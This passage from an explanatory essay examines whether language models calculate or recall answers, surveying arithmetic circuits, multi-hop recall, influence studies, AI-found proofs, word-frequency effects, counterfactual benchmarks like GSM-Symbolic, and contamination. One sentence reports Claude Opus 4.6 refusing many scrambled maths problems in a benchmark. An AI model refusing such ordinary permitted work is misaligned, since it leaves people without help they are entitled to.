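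Researchers disagree about whether to call such a method an algorithm. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it, much as the small transformer turned its dials. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models rely on a "bag of heuristics", such as neurons that promote results in a certain range or with certain digits. The circuit for 36 + 59 resembles both accounts, because each of its paths is a rough rule but together they give an exact answer.

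Long sums require more carrying. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to add three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems. It got 86% of the digits right. If the mistakes were independent, only about one 11-digit answer in five would be completely correct.

Probes could read the last digit of the column total from the model's internal numbers 98.6% of the time, and the carry 96.8% of the time. But the model seems to represent the carry as a continuous quantity. If the two columns to the right of a digit total 14 and 11, they contribute 1.4 + 0.11, or 1.51, so the carry is 1. Mistakes were rare near values like 1.5 and common near whole numbers, where a small difference changes the carry from 0 (at 0.99) to 1 (at 1.01).

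The researchers then calculated the digits from the probes' readings, replacing one reading at a time with its true value:

| Column total | Carry | Digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| from probe | from probe | 86.7% |
| true value | from probe | 90.5% |
| from probe | true value | 96.0% |

The carry is the main source of error. The model's state is close to the right one but too imprecise for difficult cases. The evidence comes mainly from probes on one small model, and Wen and colleagues have not traced the circuit that produces the carry.

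### Recall in two steps

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with those for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, it would still have answered "Austin". The model also has such a link, which works alongside the two-step path.

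This shows that a large language model can do two-step recall internally, but not how often it does. The tracing method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published successful cases.

*Physics of Language Models* suggests that the ability to answer two-step questions without writing out the first step develops late in training. In its test, a model must give a birth year that it can find only by way of another person, and it must answer directly, without writing that person's name. Every model scored at least 99% on the one-step version, but most scored close to chance on the two-step version. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

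One possible reason is that a model can learn two facts without connecting them. It may represent Texas one way when it is the answer and another way when it is the starting point. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added training examples that map each intermediate item to itself, and models trained on artificial facts could then combine pairs of facts they had never seen together. However, the paper describes the resulting method as a kind of shortcut, and the evidence for step-by-step recall in large models as suggestive rather than definitive.

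The order of the layers matters too. In the model that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examines, the intermediate item is clearly present by the fifth layer, so the model can presumably use the second fact only if it is available in a later layer. Other tasks may not work in stages like this. *All for One* (2025) found no sign of such a progression from layer to layer in mental arithmetic with three numbers.

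### Which documents influence an answer

In an n-gram table, a document affects a prediction only if it contains the words that the table is matching. Researchers can estimate how much a training document affects a transformer's answer by calculating how the answer's probability would change if the document had slightly more or less weight in training. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by influence for each of 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions were simple, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line between two points, and the models wrote out their steps.

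The 500 most influential documents included the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The researchers found answers to the reasoning questions only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence others with different numbers. The larger model's top 100 documents for each of the 20 slope questions included some that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics.

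The 5 million documents are a small sample of the training text, so influential documents containing the answers might be missing from it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in the sample, but these documents ranked low in influence. Their method also leaves out the attention heads and the later training on example answers. They don't claim that models never retrieve an answer.

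### Two results that no corpus contained

By 2026, AI models were solving problems whose answers nobody had known. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Better arrangements give n raised to a power slightly above 1, but in the best ones known, this power fell towards 1 as n grew. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that this was unavoidable.

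In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements in which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that the power can be 1.014. According to OpenAI (2026), outside mathematicians checked the proof. Most experts had believed Erdős was right, so continuing familiar statements about the problem would have led away from this result.

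The proof uses tools from algebraic number theory that specialists knew but had not expected to apply here. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The model could have learned the tools from its corpus, but it had to find how to combine them.

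The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture sets a minimum for the influence of the most influential bit. This minimum depends on how much the value varies and how many bits the polynomial multiplies together, but not on the total number of bits. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

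A research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running a non-public Anthropic model, completed a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture during the third day of a run. PSI announced the proof in November 2026. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it, and Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that human experts have also gone through it and understood it. Like the OpenAI model's disproof, it builds on earlier ideas, including some by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Later that month, AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

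### What reinforcement learning and search contributed

Developers commonly train models to reason by using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training makes successful chains of thought more probable, even if nobody has ever written anything like them. The model's probabilities are then no longer just estimates of what people would write next, as an n-gram table's are.

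How much this contributed to the two results is unclear. OpenAI describes its model as a general-purpose reasoning model but gives no details of its training. The company did not train it specifically for mathematics or connect it to a system for searching through proof strategies. The model may still have tried many approaches in its chain of thought. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman told Scientific American that AIs "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians".

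Search probably mattered more at PSI, which ran instances of its model for days and could check proofs with Lean. But Aaronson does not know how much the research system contributed compared with the model inside it.

Search helps only if the model has a reasonable chance of success. If one attempt in 100 gives a correct proof, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and a proof checker can pick it out. A smoothed n-gram table also gives every proof some probability, but it would have to find the steps largely by luck. If it got each step right one time in ten, it would complete a 100-step proof once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts.

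## How far reasoning performance still depends on word frequency

The mathematical results of 2026 show that a model can reach an answer that its training corpus did not contain, but its accuracy may still depend on that corpus. A model could calculate its answers and still get more of them right when the problem resembles common text.

### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They ask whether language models can be too big, and recommend weighing the models' financial and environmental costs and documenting their training data. The phrase concerns meaning. In lecture slides, Bender, a linguist, defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms" from its training data "without any reference to meaning". Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that readers supply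 the meaning, while "the computer just reproduced the patterns".

Salvaggio (2026), an artist who writes about AI, reads the original passage sympathetically, line by line. According to the passage's central sentence, a language model's text has no "communicative intent" and doesn't draw on a model of the world or of what the reader is thinking. Salvaggio accepts that web text is full of people sharing thoughts with a listener, but argues that training captures the form of this sharing without the intent: "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". On this view, a model that checks a live timetable is more useful but still only responds to text about a train. Salvaggio finds the claim about readers the hardest to accept, because companies tune their models to suit an imagined reader. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, also keep the metaphor. They don't deny that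 the models work, but are concerned with "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost".

Much of this is compatible with any test score. A pocket calculator, for example, adds correctly without any intention of communicating. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that the worries behind the phrase don't imply that training on text prediction limits what the finished system can do. The claim about stitching is testable, because a model that only joined up pieces of its training text would fail whenever the answer wasn't among them. The claim about world models is also testable, and Othello-GPT's internal board is hard to reconcile with it, though Salvaggio allows that a language model may have a model of its own closed world of text. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that the parrot metaphor no longer fits reasoning models because, unlike parrots,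 they "gain information from their own utterances".

A weaker claim than the parrot view is that training statistics bias what models get right. Someone can accept this and still think that models calculate. Most experiments people cite for the parrot view test only the weaker claim.

### Common numbers and likely messages

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues gave arithmetic and unit-conversion problems to GPT-style models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, and counted how often the terms in each problem occurred in it. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of terms than for the rarest tenth. This correlation may not be entirely due to frequency, because small or round numbers are both common in text and easy to calculate with. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test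 on today's leading models, because the developers keep the training text private.

Ciphers let researchers vary how familiar an answer is while keeping the rule for finding it the same. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "thinking" into "guvaxvat". *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better when the decoded message was a likely piece of English. One test message was "That's our way of thanking and what we base our work on", where "thinking" would be more likely. In another, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" instead of "decision", producing "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". "Decryption" is the rarer word in general, but the instructions had mentioned a cipher, which made it more likely in this context.

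*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes an answer in which GPT-4o showed both calculation and a bias toward ordinary English. The model had to shift each letter of "udnler coptzh" back three places in the alphabet, which gives "rakibo zlmqwe", but it wrote "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, and the model must have been applying the rule, since no corpus is likely to pair "zlmqwe" with "coptzh". In the first word, it got two letters right and then completed them as an ordinary English word.

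OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason with a chain of thought. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the *Embers* tests on a preview version. The model's accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The rarity of the task, however, affected o1 much less than it affected earlier models. It correctly formed 100% of acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters, although the second task took far more tokens. The paper also tested harder versions of two tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at putting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. It decoded likely messages about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, but on less likely messages it did worse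 with 12, the rarer shift.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports the same kind of gap in GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, which do well on the common shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse on others. Adding a written strategy to the prompt helped most on the uncommon shifts, possibly because it explained how to continue from Z to A. The strategy also helped two weaker reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini at its low setting. If it helped by explaining that step, the models needed a clearer procedure, which would not help a lookup table with missing entries.

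The strongest models of 2026 can decode much stranger text. For *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, in 13 ways. They reversed the letters of each word, for instance, or wove two problems together letter by letter. The prompt explained how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. Five models with public parameters did worse, with average accuracy losses of up to 54%. Both the rarity of the scrambled text and the way it splits into unhelpful tokens could have caused these losses. The five models also lost accuracy on ordinary problems after solving several others in the same context.

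### Familiar tasks with one thing changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed an assumption behind each of 11 familiar tasks. One such change is from base ten to base nine, where 47 + 35 is 83 instead of 82. The column method is the same in both bases, but nearly all the sums in a corpus are in base ten. GPT-4 solved a fair number of the altered problems but did consistently and substantially worse than on the usual versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that such models may have some abstract skill at these tasks but often rely on narrow procedures that don't transfer.

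Critics used a similar method to challenge evidence that language models can solve analogies. In the usual alphabet, if "abc" becomes "abd", then "ijk" becomes "ijl". In a reordered alphabet, the model has to look up which letter follows "k". *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) responds with evidence that models can solve analogies in reordered alphabets too.

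A similar effect was still present in June 2026. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) gave models questions about a database, then altered the facts in the database without changing the questions or the steps needed to answer them. The accuracy of GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model, did not fall on questions that required a single lookup, but it fell by 10 percentage points on questions of medium difficulty and by 19 on the hardest, from 77% to 58%.

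The model can evidently read an altered fact, but it makes more mistakes when it has to combine several, perhaps because it falls back on remembered facts partway through. Memory could also be inflating the 77%, because a model that misreads a true table can sometimes still recall the right answer. The gap may therefore reflect both the harm from memory on the altered tables and the help from it on the original ones.

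### School problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, reported the best-known test of this kind. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and wrote 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. In other versions they added further steps, or a clause that was irrelevant to the answer. They tested 25 models. Here are four of them, with the percentage of questions each got right:

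| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82 | 45 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Changing only the names hurt performance less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models can't reason logically and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". Replicating reasoning steps is very different from looking up answers. Each new version has its own answer, as the problem about Mira's beads does, so a model that copied the old answer would nearly always be wrong, yet even Gemma2-9b-it got 79% right.

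The drop after a change of numbers turned out to be weak evidence. By luck alone, a model that gets 80% of questions right will typically score about four points higher or lower on another set of 100. The new numbers were also larger. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* gives the example of a question whose original total is 62 toys, while its template draws totals between 100 and 500. Estimates for Phi-3.5-mini suggest that it would do all three calculations in that question correctly 87% of the time with smaller numbers and 82% with the template's numbers. If other templates are similar, arithmetic errors could account for most of this model's six-point drop. They would explain much less for Llama-3-8B, whose arithmetic was hardly less accurate with larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under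 these critics' assumptions, though they don't share those assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, using a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant drop, and larger numbers accounted for about half of these drops. For five of the eight, the drop was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which had the model write a short program to do the arithmetic. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation except learned patterns.

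A drop that isn't statistically significant can still be real, especially with only 100 original questions. All 20 models also had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent. But the stronger models' scores fell little in the original experiment, and GPT-4o scored 95% on both versions.

### Irrelevant clauses

The last column of the GSM-Symbolic results shows much larger drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

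*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new version of this test, run in March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On all 945, scores fell about as sharply as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the clause added to each question was irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed. On those, the models lost between zero and two points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

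Some of the rejected clauses were ambiguous. If a problem mentions that a later review changed three of a player's baskets from three points to two, the total probably should change. But the check also rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which a careful reader would ignore. A language model may also mark as ambiguous the same clauses that mislead language models, and removing those would make the drop disappear whatever its cause. The drop also disappeared in a second check, by Claude Opus, which kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, but the two checkers could share a weakness.

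Ambiguous wording doesn't explain every mistake from 2024, either. One question asked what Liam should pay now for school supplies, and added that prices had been 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but the preview version of o1 took off 10% and answered $261.90. Still, the retest shows that an irrelevant clause is not enough to make current models fail, and that the sharp drop in performance reported in 2024 was at least partly due to flawed questions.

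### Lookup, calculation and frequency

These experiments can distinguish a plain count table from a model that calculates, because the two should fail in different places:

| Kind of system | Problem in the corpus | New problem of a common kind | New problem of a rare kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count table | right | wrong | wrong |
| Calculation shaped by training text | right | usually right | right less often |
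| Calculation by a reliable program | right | right | right |

The data fit the middle row. A count table would decode almost none of the new cipher messages, but o1-preview decoded 47% of even the least likely ones. A program that applied the cipher rule would score the same on likely and unlikely messages, which o1-preview did not. Nguyen's n-gram rules matched a transformer's top prediction for 68% to 79% of tokens, but this was on ordinary text, where few predictions depend on solving a problem.

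Uncertain calculation can explain why word frequency matters more for some problems than for others. Suppose the correct word is "thanking", and a model's decoding favours it over "thinking" by 10 to 1, but "way of thinking" is 1,000 times as common as "way of thanking". If the model multiplies the two ratios, as IBM's speech recognisers did with sound and word probabilities, it will favour "thinking" by 100 to 1. If better decoding favours "thanking" by 100,000 to 1, the model will favour "thanking" by 100 to 1, even though its expectations about English haven't changed. Frequency should therefore matter less the more reliably the model calculates.

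o1-preview performed worse on rare tasks than on common ones mostly when the researchers made the tasks harder. GPT-5.4-Mini did no worse on altered facts until it had to combine them. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias could enter when a model writes its chain of thought or when it chooses between possible chains, but they couldn't check because o1's chains were hidden.

People are sensitive to frequency too. A proofreader can read "thanking" as "thinking", and someone who has learned to add in base nine will still be slower at it than in base ten. As the critique in ICLR Blogposts points out, people also make mistakes when a familiar problem comes with new numbers, such as copying a number wrongly or forgetting a carry. These mistakes don't show that people were looking up the answers, so sensitivity to frequency alone can't establish whether a model is looking up answers or calculating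 them. The evidence for calculation comes from correct answers to new problems and from circuits such as the one that adds 36 and 59.

### Contamination and near-duplicates

The best reply to this argument is that nobody outside the companies knows which problems are new to the models. Developers of leading models rarely disclose their training text, and Xu and colleagues' search of web text suggests that test questions often end up in it, which researchers call contamination. Even if a question is missing from the training text, the same problem may be there with different names.

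Near-duplicates allow a more flexible kind of lookup. A model might find a similar problem, copy its steps and put in the new numbers. Its accuracy would also decline gradually as problems became rarer, because rare problems have fewer close matches. A gradual decline is therefore evidence against a plain count table, but not against this kind of matching.

Tests can also unintentionally reward familiarity. Golikov and colleagues scrambled the wording of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 but kept the original answers, so a model that unscrambled enough of the text to recognise a problem could have remembered its answer. The result is good evidence that the best models can decode such text, but weaker evidence that they then solved the mathematics.

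Writing problems in abstract symbols doesn't stop familiarity from helping a model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a logic problem that was a disguised graph-colouring puzzle, in which linked points must have different colours. Gemini 3.1 worked out what the symbols stood for and used facts about graphs. According to the paper, such problems carry "structural fingerprints" of their sources, so a good score may partly reflect knowledge of a familiar type of puzzle, although uncovering the hidden structure is "itself a hard reasoning act".

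Contamination can explain some scores better than others. It could easily account for a correct answer to an old AIME problem. If someone has just changed the numbers in a school problem, the model can't have memorized the new answer, though it may have memorized the steps. A model that learns those steps from one problem and carries them out correctly on new numbers is following a procedure, as a pupil does after seeing a worked example. The disagreement is then about how general the model's procedures are. Contamination also can't explain a proof that nobody had written before, such as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, but such successes don't show how reliable a model is on ordinary unfamiliar problems.

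To measure that reliability, researchers would need a strong model whose training text is public. They could then count the near-duplicates of each test problem in that text, much as Razeghi and colleagues counted terms in the Pile, and see how accuracy changes as their number falls to zero.
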